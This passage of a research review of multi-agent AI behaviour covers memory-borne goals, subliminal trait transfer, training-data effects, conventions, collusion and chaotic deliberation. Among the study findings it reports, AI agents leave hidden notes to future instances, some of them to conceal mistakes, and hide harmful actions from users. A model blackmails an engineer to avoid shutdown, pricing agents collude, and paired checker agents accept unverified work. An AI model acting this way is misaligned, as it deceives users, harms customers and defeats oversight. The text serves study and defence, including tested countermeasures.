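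Some evidence suggests that agents write such notes without a researcher prompting them. Das and colleagues list several cases from other organisations, though nobody has published how often they occur. An early version of Claude left hidden notes for future instances of itself. OpenAI models added unauthorised instructions, including some to conceal mistakes, to the summaries they write for themselves when their context fills up. The UK AI Security Institute reported misaligned goals that persisted through such summaries during a cybersecurity test.

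A goal stored in memory can last a long time. In ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. In eight of the ten, these sessions added many new notes, and in five of those eight the second agent still acted on the old goal at close to the maximum rate after all 100 sessions. The other three were the most harmful scenarios in the test. In one, an agent in the eleventh session noticed the instruction and wrote a warning beside it. In another, the first intervening agent flagged it as suspicious. In the third, the goal lost its effect as other notes accumulated. The intervening agents could add notes but not delete them, which probably made the goals last longer than they would in a system that cleans up its memory.

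Replacing the model doesn't necessarily help either. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on inherited notes in 1 of 8 runs when it had written them itself, but in 5 of 8 when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written them. In another, switching from its own notes to those of Gemini 3.6 Flash raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 2 of 8 to 8 of 8. The stronger model seldom wrote the bad note but readily followed one. A company that upgrades its agent and keeps the old memory file could therefore get behaviour it wouldn't expect from testing the new model or using the old one.

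In the condition with explicit goals, the second agents took the harmful action in 72% of runs where it was possible. They also attempted it in 32% of runs where it was blocked or out of place, so they were not plotting carefully. A supervisor who watches for blocked attempts would catch some of these. But in 53% of the successful runs, the agent told its user nothing that revealed the action.

Das and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, another model read every note before storage and discarded the ones it judged hostile. With explicit goals, this cut the share of successful runs from 58% to 27%. The success rate fell from 48% to 14% for plainly harmful goals, but only from 68% to 40% for goals that were merely undesirable in context, because those notes often read like ordinary office policy. For example, "Always soften the customer's wording" might be a sensible rule or might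 go against the customer's wishes, depending on what the customer asked for.

The second defence removed the memory tool. The first agent then wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions. The researchers compared the two defences on 156 combinations of model and scenario, where 71% of runs succeeded with no defence, 34% with the auditing model and 11% without the memory tool. Removing the tool worked better because the second agent had to find and open the file while doing something else. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw the same weakness in ideas stored outside the startup file. Both studies suggest that automatic loading makes memory much more dangerous, and that developers can remove much of the danger by having agents look up old notes only when a task requires them.

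Neither study shows whether a short warning would work as well against inherited goals as it did against self-spreading ideas. Das and colleagues didn't test one, but they expect inherited goals to be harder to stop, because the next agent trusts the note as its own record, whereas it has to be persuaded to adopt a self-spreading idea. They recommend checking, when an agent tries to act, whether the current task justifies the action, regardless of what is in its notes.

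### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training can pass a trait from one model to another even when the training data never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) summarise the original procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, which means they train an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. The student never sees the instruction about cats, yet when asked for its favourite animal, it names the cat much more often than before.

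Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument about models that start from the same weights. In its simplest form, let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the untrained student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by η · Jᵀ J δ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

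δ · (η Jᵀ J δ) = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers and the trait concerns cats. If the two models started from different weights, each has its own J, so the formula no longer contains a square and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only small steps, and developers can't use it to predict which traits will transfer or how strongly.

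Experimental evidence mostly indicates that a shared origin matters for transfer between models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether skills transfer too. A Qwen model trained on a teacher's answers to general instructions became better at counting letters, although the answers had nothing to do with that skill. It remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A Nemotron model scored 9.5% after the same kind of training, compared with 9.3% for its control.

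The rule has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied families of small models that differ in only one respect, such as their starting weights or the order of their training data. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different data order, 19% of runs exceeded every control, with a median gain of only 0.8 points, but the largest gain in that group was 61 points. Transfer between unrelated models was thus usually negligible but occasionally very large, which makes it hard to forecast from a few trials. Swapping teacher and student could also change the size of the effect considerably.

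Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much in practice. They argue that it comes from LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's weights fixed. In their experiments, the effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One Qwen model answered "wolf" 9% of the time before training and 50% afterwards when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13%.

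Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. But their model was more than 40 times smaller than that Qwen model, and neither result shows what happens in large commercial systems. The dependence on context makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it also means that a tester who uses a different system prompt may miss a trait that is there.

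Part of the signal can lie simply in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the teacher's output. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. They also tested a form of training that developers increasingly use, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Preferences passed more consistently this way and with less training. A few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 gave.

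Most of this evidence concerns favourite animals, and it is harder to interpret than it looks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that testing with a teacher that loves owls can't show whether the student has learned to like owls or only to mention them. The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire clusters of traits related to the teacher's, so a developer who checks only for the original trait could miss the related ones.

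Whether agents share a base model is probably the most useful thing to check when they learn from one another's output. Transfer is strongest when a company trains its next model on the output of its last one and builds both on the same base model. A model trained on web text from thousands of unrelated agents mostly gets weak transfer.

#### The same associations without training

Hidden associations can also influence agents through ordinary messages, without changing any agent's weights. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents to favour a certain number and to share its enthusiasm. The underlying model loosely associated that number with an animal. Each agent then talked to the next in a chain, and the researchers excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

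For lions, the first agent named the animal on average 427 times as often as an agent that had had no conversation, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. But talking about any number changed the answers considerably. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the increase was 20-fold for the first agent and twofold for the sixth. The effect was still statistically significant at the end of the chain for three of the ten animals tested.

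The effect on truthfulness was tiny. In a chain of three agents, scores differed by 1 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third, depending on whether the numbers were chosen to make the model more or less accurate. The conversation itself lowered scores more. The third agent scored about 74% with either kind of number, compared with 78.7% for an agent with neutral instructions and no conversation. A hidden bias can therefore pass between agents, but in this experiment it weakened along the chain.

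### What models learn from texts about AI

Training data also contain a lot of text about AI systems, such as science fiction, news reports and research on how AI might go wrong. A model may learn from these texts how an AI assistant typically behaves, and behave that way when someone addresses it as one.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. The four models had the same design but differed in what their training data said about AI. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the data of two others. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave the models thousands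 of situations with two possible actions and recorded how often each model chose the misaligned one.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents (%) | Misaligned choices, other situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
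| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The last column is the better test because the added documents didn't cover those situations. In them, the bad examples made no difference, while the good ones cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. Good examples also worked much better than removing the discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with no examples of AI in high-stakes situations has little information about what a good choice would be.

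Commercial models go through post-training after this stage, to make them helpful and safe. The good examples still helped afterwards. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. More surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. The researchers think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. They say they have no clear explanation for several of these effects.

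These models had only 6.9 billion weights, and pretraining cost too much to repeat the runs. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting with tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides evidence from more capable models. It addresses a failure seen in Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the model's safety training had mostly consisted of chat and hadn't covered agents with tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In one of the tests, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

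Stories may have helped to cause the problem, so the researchers tested whether other stories might reduce it. They trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, together with fiction about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

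Training on examples of correct behaviour reduced misalignment less than training that included the reasons behind it. Thousands of transcripts in which an AI turned down temptations much like those in the tests lowered the average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas lowered it to about 1%. A set of test-like transcripts 28 times as large produced the same result, but the model trained on the conversations did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

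Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the test situations can make a model look safer without making it much safer elsewhere, which makes the remaining problems harder for developers to find. They also acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

Reports of misbehaving agents, and the agents' own posts, will presumably end up in the training data of later models. If the results from small models hold for large ones, developers can more than offset their effect with a modest amount of well-chosen text. But they would have to add that text deliberately and check the outcome, because the bad examples had such odd effects.

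### What a fresh test leaves out

Testers normally start an agent with a clean memory, which would have been badly misleading in the scenarios that Das and colleagues built. Agents whose predecessor had neutral instructions never took the harmful action, but the same models took it in more than half of runs when they had notes from a misaligned predecessor whose goal had been explicit. Testing with a clean memory leaves out part of the agent's input. A company can fix this by running the test with a copy of the memory file the agent actually uses.

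Checks on these agents are hard to keep current because each session may change the file, and a result from last month may no longer describe the agent. After 100 sessions, some of the files in the study held nearly 60 kilobytes of added notes, or roughly 10,000 words. One person could read that much in an hour, but could not do so for a thousand agents every week, and the auditing model shows how much a quick screening misses.

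Weights can't be read like a memory file, so a developer has to find an acquired trait through behaviour, and the trait may appear only under certain conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports experiments with OpenAI models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers then trained them on ordinary helpful conversations. The models did better on standard tests as this training increased, but even after the largest amount, they still gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding.

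Inspecting the training data has limits too. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that gave unsafe or discriminatory answers after training on examples that were all acceptable in their original context, so checking examples one at a time may not be enough. The effect of training data can also depend on what the model learned earlier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment in a small artificial setting, where models pretrained on different mixes of data all received the same kind of narrow harmful training. On the hardest task, they gave misaligned answers outside the area of that training about 7% to 15% of the time, depending on the pretraining mix.

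A tester who knew that a model had learned from insecure code could add a coding prompt to the tests and find the problem quickly. If the model was trained on data collected from thousands of agents, the tester may not know which prompt to try.

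## How groups of agents settle on shared behaviour

The behaviours described so far each spread from a source, such as one agent's cheat, one agent's note or one model's training. Groups can also settle on a behaviour that no member brought to them. For example, people who use the same corridor every morning soon pass each other on the same side without discussing it. This is a convention, a way of acting that members of a group follow because the others do. Groups of language models form conventions too. It is often easy to forecast whether they will agree, but chance may determine which convention they adopt.

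### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with a simple exercise called the naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play it, with all the agents in a group running on the same model. A turn goes like this:

1. The software picks two agents at random and shows both of them ten letters, in shuffled order.
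2. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent learns what the other picked and adds the turn to its memory, which holds its last five turns.
5. The software picks another pair, and the game repeats.

Each agent has instructions to collect points for itself, with no mention of a group or a common letter. At first, two agents match only about one time in ten. But an agent that gets a match tends to keep that letter, so its next partners see it too, and the letter spreads. With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did groups that could choose from the entire alphabet.

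The agents mostly followed a simple rule, repeating a choice after a match and switching after a mismatch. In a version of the game with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 followed this rule 99.4% of the time after a match and 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. An older mathematical model of the game, which uses no language model, produces a similar curve of rising agreement.

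The winning letter is harder to predict. When the list included A, agents preferred it from the start and the group always settled on it. In other cases, the group had a bias that its members lacked when tested alone. The Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time with an empty memory and 48.7% of the time after one turn, both consistent with no preference. After two turns, it chose M 56.3% of the time.

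Much of this bias came from agents that had failed once with each letter. They chose M 85% of the time if they had tried M first, and 55% of the time if they had tried Q first. Those two figures would add up to 100% for a neutral agent. The bias then grows, because M turns up in more of the successful turns that agents remember. Tests that always started with an empty memory would have missed the bias, but a tester could have found it in advance by giving one agent each possible short history.

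#### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it usually kept using it. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter and looked for the critical mass, the share of committed dissenters needed to change a group's convention. In a similar experiment with people, the critical mass was about 25%.

For language models, the share of dissenters needed to change a group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%. Llama 3 groups needed only 2%, or one dissenter among 48 agents, when they had settled on the letter they were less inclined to choose. Llama 2 groups that had settled on their favoured letter needed 67%, so the dissenters had to outnumber everyone else. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter without any dissenters. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three turns instead of five, but the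 range is too wide for any rule of thumb. Ashery and colleagues also tested models that are now old, and nothing was at stake in the choice of letter. An engineer who wanted to know how many hostile agents it takes to change a group's convention would have to measure it for that model and that convention.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the points and let each agent see the whole group. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The software then picks one agent at a time, shows it what all the others currently favour and prompts it to choose again.

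Let m be the lead of the first option as a share of the group, so that m is 1 if everyone favours it, 0 in a tie and −1 if nobody does. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ · [1 + tanh(β · m)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The only number that differs between models is β, which the researchers call the majority force. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, each of which tends to line up with the rest.

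Suppose 60 of 100 agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of 69%, which is more than its 60% share, so the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55% and the lead tends to shrink. The switch from shrinking to growing happens at β = 1.

Full agreement requires a stronger pull (β) towards the majority, because agents occasionally stray. In a unanimous group, each agent strays with a probability of roughly e^(−2β) on its turn, so about N · e^(−2β) of N agents stray each time they have all had a turn. This number falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues use this threshold to separate groups that agree quickly from groups that practically never agree.

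For most models, β falls as the group grows, so groups above a certain size can no longer agree. The researchers estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, which suggests that newer models could agree in very large ones, though the experiments included no models released after 2024.

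Measuring β therefore makes it possible to forecast whether a group will agree and roughly how long that will take, but not which option will win. When 1,000 agents start by choosing at random between two options, one is usually ahead by a couple of dozen, say 512 to 488, and that lead usually grows until every agent has chosen the same option. Predicting the winner before the start is no better than guessing, but the first tally makes the forecast much better. In the naming game, some letters won more often than others, but with ten letters to choose from, no letter won every time.

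Chance events early on probably matter most when agents have no reason to prefer either option. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models group discussions in which each agent keeps being pulled back towards an underlying belief. The groups settled within the range of those beliefs. A forecaster who could estimate the beliefs could therefore predict roughly where the discussion would end, though not the exact point.

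In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo told the science journalist Öz (2026) that groups of individually well-behaved agents could settle into harmful behaviour through conformity alone. The experiment can't show that, because neither option was harmful and the choice had no consequences. Agents also may not conform when the majority is breaking a rule. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Vaid's study, for example, never copied a cheat. De Marzo was more cautious about the result, calling it a basic ingredient of cooperation and not evidence that agents can work together on complex tasks.

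### Copies of one model choose alike

Agents can also make the same choice without influencing one another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each could choose any name for its branch (a separate working copy of the code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

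This sameness makes any single choice easier to predict. A guess of "mvp-game-loop" for every agent would have been right 60% of the time, even though many names were possible. But the sameness also means that if one agent makes a mistake, many others are likely to make it too.

In the earlier invented example, each of 1,000 runs had a 3% chance of deleting the wrong file. In the extreme case, the agents are so alike that they all make the same choice, so 97 batches out of 100 have no deletions and the other three have 1,000 each. Nearly every day looks safer than it would with independent agents, and a company that watched the system for a month might well conclude that it never deletes the wrong file.

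Anthropic saw a shared choice turn into a shared loss in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting always pays the individual more, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. When the game repeats, players can protect cooperation by punishing defectors later. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, yet they all arrived at the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which cut everyone's score. (In another test, agents with the same idea about how to get ahead flooded a shared job queue.)

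Acting alike can also hurt people outside the group. Suppose two shops buy the same kettle wholesale for $10, and customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper. If one charges $15, the other can charge $14.99 and take all the customers. The first shop then cuts its price further, and the undercutting continues until the price is barely above $10. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If both shops stayed at $15, they would earn more and customers would pay more, but each shop would be tempted to undercut the other, and in most countries an agreement to hold the price is illegal.

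Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each with the same wholesale price and instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. The telling sign of collusion is a shared price that stays well above cost, since equal prices alone can also result from fierce competition.

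*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when two sellers take pricing advice from the same model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, which its answers follow with varying consistency. At low consistency, competition is the only lasting outcome, but above a critical level, collusion becomes possible. Developers normally make a model more consistent so that its behaviour is easier to predict, but in this market doing so could harm customers.

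Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ from one another more than its own agents did, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. It still expects them to be more alike than people in the same situation would be.

### Pairs that stop checking each other

Companies often have one agent check another's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested how long such checking lasts, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on their experiment. Two agents work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, both finish a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is that they may accept only after receiving the complete log of how the other agent did the task. But a log runs to thousands of characters, and the agents can send each other only about 1,000 per episode, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything.

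After each episode the agents find out whether their verdicts were right and earn 10 points for each correct one. If p is the probability that the partner's work is correct, accepting it unseen earns 10 · p points on average and rejecting it earns 10 · (1 − p). The untrained model that Luo and colleagues studied did its tasks correctly 87% of the time, so accepting unseen work, which broke the rule, earned an average of 8.7 points, while rejecting it, which followed the rule, earned 1.3. The instructions told agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule.

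Most pairs gradually began breaking the rule. Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, this happened in 66% of all episodes and became the pair's settled habit in 79% of runs. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used to compare models, the rate ranged from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best on the tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes.

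Rzeczpospolita reports that the pairs arrived at this behaviour in different ways. Agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to accept in 90% of their runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually broke the rule first and the other followed after seeing it rewarded. In 68% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, both agents decided separately that the rule no longer applied. A supervisor who searched the messages in those runs for a conspiracy would find none, because two copies of one model had drawn the same conclusion from the same feedback.

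"Collusion" is a harsh word for some of this, because the rule made approval impossible, most of the work was good, and people in an office with such a rule would probably ignore it too. Still, the agents' checking became nearly useless. Untrained Qwen agents rejected only 25% of defective work across all the conditions that Luo and colleagues tested, including some where the full log could be sent.

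The drift was also quite predictable to anyone who had worked out the payoffs beforehand. No untrained agent in that study accepted without the log in the first episode, so a test that lasted one episode would have found perfect compliance. The probability that an agent gave in was 30% after it had first been marked wrong for a rejection that followed the rule, and 83% after the third time. By the sixth episode, every agent had given in at least once.

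#### What ended the collusion

Rzeczpospolita reports that erasing the agents' memory eliminated the behaviour. Changing the reward helped in at least one case. When the researchers rewarded acceptance itself instead of correct verdicts, Gemini 3.7 Flash's collusion rate fell from 72% to zero, perhaps because the agents could no longer justify accepting as a way of being accurate.

Collusion can continue after the reward that started it stops. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let 45 pairs of agents on three models form the habit in a similar game, then resumed each pair's saved history with one thing changed. When the change was a notice that rewards had stopped, pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. Fining agents 10 points for each improper acceptance made no significant difference.

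Replacing one of the two agents with a fresh copy had a limited effect. With no reward, the newcomer never accepted improperly, but the old agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept improperly too. In runs where the newcomer used a different model, the improper acceptances returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 cases. By contrast, older pricing programs that learn by trial and error stop colluding when they meet a new rival. Cahyono suggests that language models learn a more general rule, that a summary is good enough evidence, and that this rule doesn't depend on the partner.

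Wiping both agents' memories did end the collusion in every case, and so did fixing the cause. Once the agents learned that complete logs would now fit, they read them and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. A company in this position should probably check for a rule that is impossible to follow before it looks for an agent at fault.

Luo and colleagues tried to train the behaviour away while leaving the memory and the misleading feedback in place. Punishing agents for accepting bad work is awkward because the required penalty depends on how good the partner is. If a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty must exceed 11 points for a partner that is right 87% of the time, and must be higher still for a better partner. So the researchers made the reward depend on whether the agent had the log. Without the log, an agent scored 0 for rejecting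 the work and −1 for accepting it, even if the work was correct. With the log, it scored 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

After fewer than 200 training interactions, an open model's collusion rate fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, with no detectable loss of ability at the tasks. When paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with an untrained partner. But both training and testing used this one game, and the method requires evidence that software can check, so a rule such as "accept only good reasoning" would be much harder to enforce.

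### Learners that never settle

Most of the groups described so far settled into stable behaviour, but mathematicians and physicists have shown that players who adapt to each other may never do so. Their theorems and simulations show what mutual adaptation can do in principle, and they are about simple learners that follow a fixed formula and can't read, talk or decide to stop playing.

Let Alice and Bob play a game over and over. Alice uses move i with probability xᵢ and Bob uses it with probability yᵢ. The tables A and B list their payoffs. The replicator equation for two learners is

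dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · [(Ay)ᵢ − x · Ay]

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ · [(Bx)ᵢ − y · Bx].

(Ay)ᵢ is Alice's average payoff from move i against Bob's current habits, and x · Ay is her average payoff across her whole mixture of moves. She plays a move more often if it earns more than her average and less often if it earns less. Bob adjusts in the same way. *Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games* gives longer equations for learners that gradually forget, and these reduce to the equations here when memory is perfect.

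Rock-paper-scissors is an example, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If Bob plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, Alice averages 0.25 points with paper, 0 with rock and −0.25 with scissors. If she has been mixing her moves equally, her overall average is 0, so her use of paper grows at a rate of 25% per unit of time. As she plays more paper, scissors becomes a better move for Bob, and once he switches to it, paper is no longer a good choice for Alice. Each player's adjustment changes which move is best for the other, so both keep adjusting.

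Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that this chase can be chaotic. In a generalised zero-sum version of the game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the players' habits follow a simple path from some starting points and a chaotic one from others. When the game is not zero-sum, Sato and colleagues found temporary chaos.

Chaos does surprisingly little harm in this game. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that the system keeps returning almost exactly to where it began, and that both players' average earnings over time match what ideal play would give them. Alice's long-run average earnings are therefore predictable, even though her moves in the distant future are not.

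Learners settle on stable behaviour less reliably in larger games. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two learners 50 possible moves each and drew the payoffs at random. Each learner kept a running score for every move, let old results fade at a set rate, and used high-scoring moves more often. Learning usually settled down when the players had opposed interests and short memories. When their payoffs were unrelated and their memories long, their behaviour cycled or became chaotic. In the most extreme cases, the probability of a move was high for a while and then fell to as low as 10⁻⁷².

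Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games can't be learned by any method, because the players' strategies change in too many dimensions for a player to find a pattern in past data. They also show that the kind of behaviour to expect can be estimated beforehand from how closely the players' payoffs are related and how long the players' memories are. An engineer could therefore learn in advance that exact forecasts will fail.

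*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the analysis beyond two players. As players are added, the range of conditions under which learning reaches a single stable outcome shrinks towards zero. Learning then tends towards chaos if the players have opposed interests, but settles on one of many stable outcomes if they have common interests. The naming game looks like an extreme case of common interests, since a match rewards both agents equally. Its groups did settle, but it was hard to forecast which outcome they would reach.

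However, the work on population games found that even learners with strongly aligned interests can behave chaotically instead of settling if they adjust in steps of a fixed size. These learners keep failing to coordinate and do worse on average than they could. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* predicts that unpredictability will dominate in large, varied groups, because chaos appears even in tiny ones. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from rock-paper-scissors games.

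#### How fast a forecast fails

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points move apart exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by e₀, the error after t rounds is about

e₀ · exp(λ · t),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Suppose λ is 0.05 per round and the first measurement is off by one part in a million. The error reaches full size when exp(0.05 · t) equals a million, which takes ln(1,000,000) / 0.05, or about 276 rounds. Now suppose the forecaster measures a million times more finely, so that the error starts at one part in a trillion. It reaches full size after about 553 rounds. A millionfold improvement has only doubled the length of the forecast.

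Better measurement therefore extends forecasts only up to a limit, as it does for the weather, but that limit can be far off. The one-in-a-million error grows only about twelvefold over the next 50 rounds, so a forecaster who needs only those rounds has no trouble.

### Looking for chaos in language-model groups

Nobody has shown that groups of language-model agents are chaotic in this strict sense. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, have come closest to measuring chaos in such groups. They had committees of five agents discuss a policy question for 20 rounds and then recommend one of three options. They removed all randomness from the runs on their own computers, so an exact rerun gave an identical discussion. They then reworded or reformatted the question in 19 ways without changing its facts, and compared the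 resulting discussions with one another and with the original.

The discussions diverged in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed. The wording affected the outcome even when the agents judged independently, but discussion usually made the effect larger.

The researchers also ran committees on commercial models, repeating each run with the same text at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to remove most randomness. They estimated how fast the runs diverged on one health-policy question. The rate was 0.022 per round for five copies of one model, 0.054 when the copies had different roles and 0.095 when the agents ran on different models without roles. Mixing models without roles therefore made the discussions less repeatable, even though mixing is an obvious remedy for correlated mistakes. With both mixed models and roles, the rate was 0.052, so the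 two effects did not add together.

These rates lie on either side of the 0.05 in the worked example, but they don't justify the same conclusion. Shimao and colleagues measured them over rounds 3 to 20, enough time for differences to grow by a factor of about 1.5 at the lowest rate and 5 at the highest. That is too little growth to distinguish an exponential from a steady drift, and an error of one in a million would still be negligible at five times the size. The companies' servers also added new noise during the runs. The researchers call their figures working measures of instability and say they have not proved chaos.

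Unlike smooth equations, language models may also stop some tiny changes from spreading. A model that always picks the most likely next word will pick the same word after a tiny change in its internal numbers, unless two words were almost tied. If the word stays the same, so does the text that other agents read. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) finds that in individual models, rounding errors have no effect on the output for some inputs, while for others the output is extremely sensitive to them.

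Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this in a committee of AI agents by altering one agent's internal numbers at a chosen word. When the agent had been close to choosing a different word, the text changed within the next ten words or word fragments in 604 of 5,120 attempts. When the choice had been clear, the text changed in none of 2,560 attempts. The researchers then followed 15 of the changed discussions to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the committee reached a different decision in only three. Because the researchers had selected these cases, the result does not estimate how often decisions would change in use.

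A committee's designers can reduce the drift by shortening the agents' memory. When Shimao and colleagues cut the number of earlier arguments the agents remembered from 15 to 3, the discussions separated more slowly in all four scenarios they tried. Galla and Farmer's simple learners also settled more readily with short memories, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

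## What access to information about people and the world changes

Shimao and colleagues could rerun a committee's discussion because they controlled every word the agents read. Nobody has that control over an agent that searches the web, opens email or looks through company files. Such an agent's behavior depends on its weights, its instructions and the text it retrieves. A developer fixes the weights and instructions, but the retrieved text can change whenever someone edits a page or sends a message. The agent may therefore fail a test it passed a week earlier, even though nobody has changed its weights or instructions.

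This adds to the randomness in a model's own output, because the user may type the same request while the model receives a different input. If r stands for the text the agent happens to retrieve, the probability of a given failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(r) · P(failure | r),

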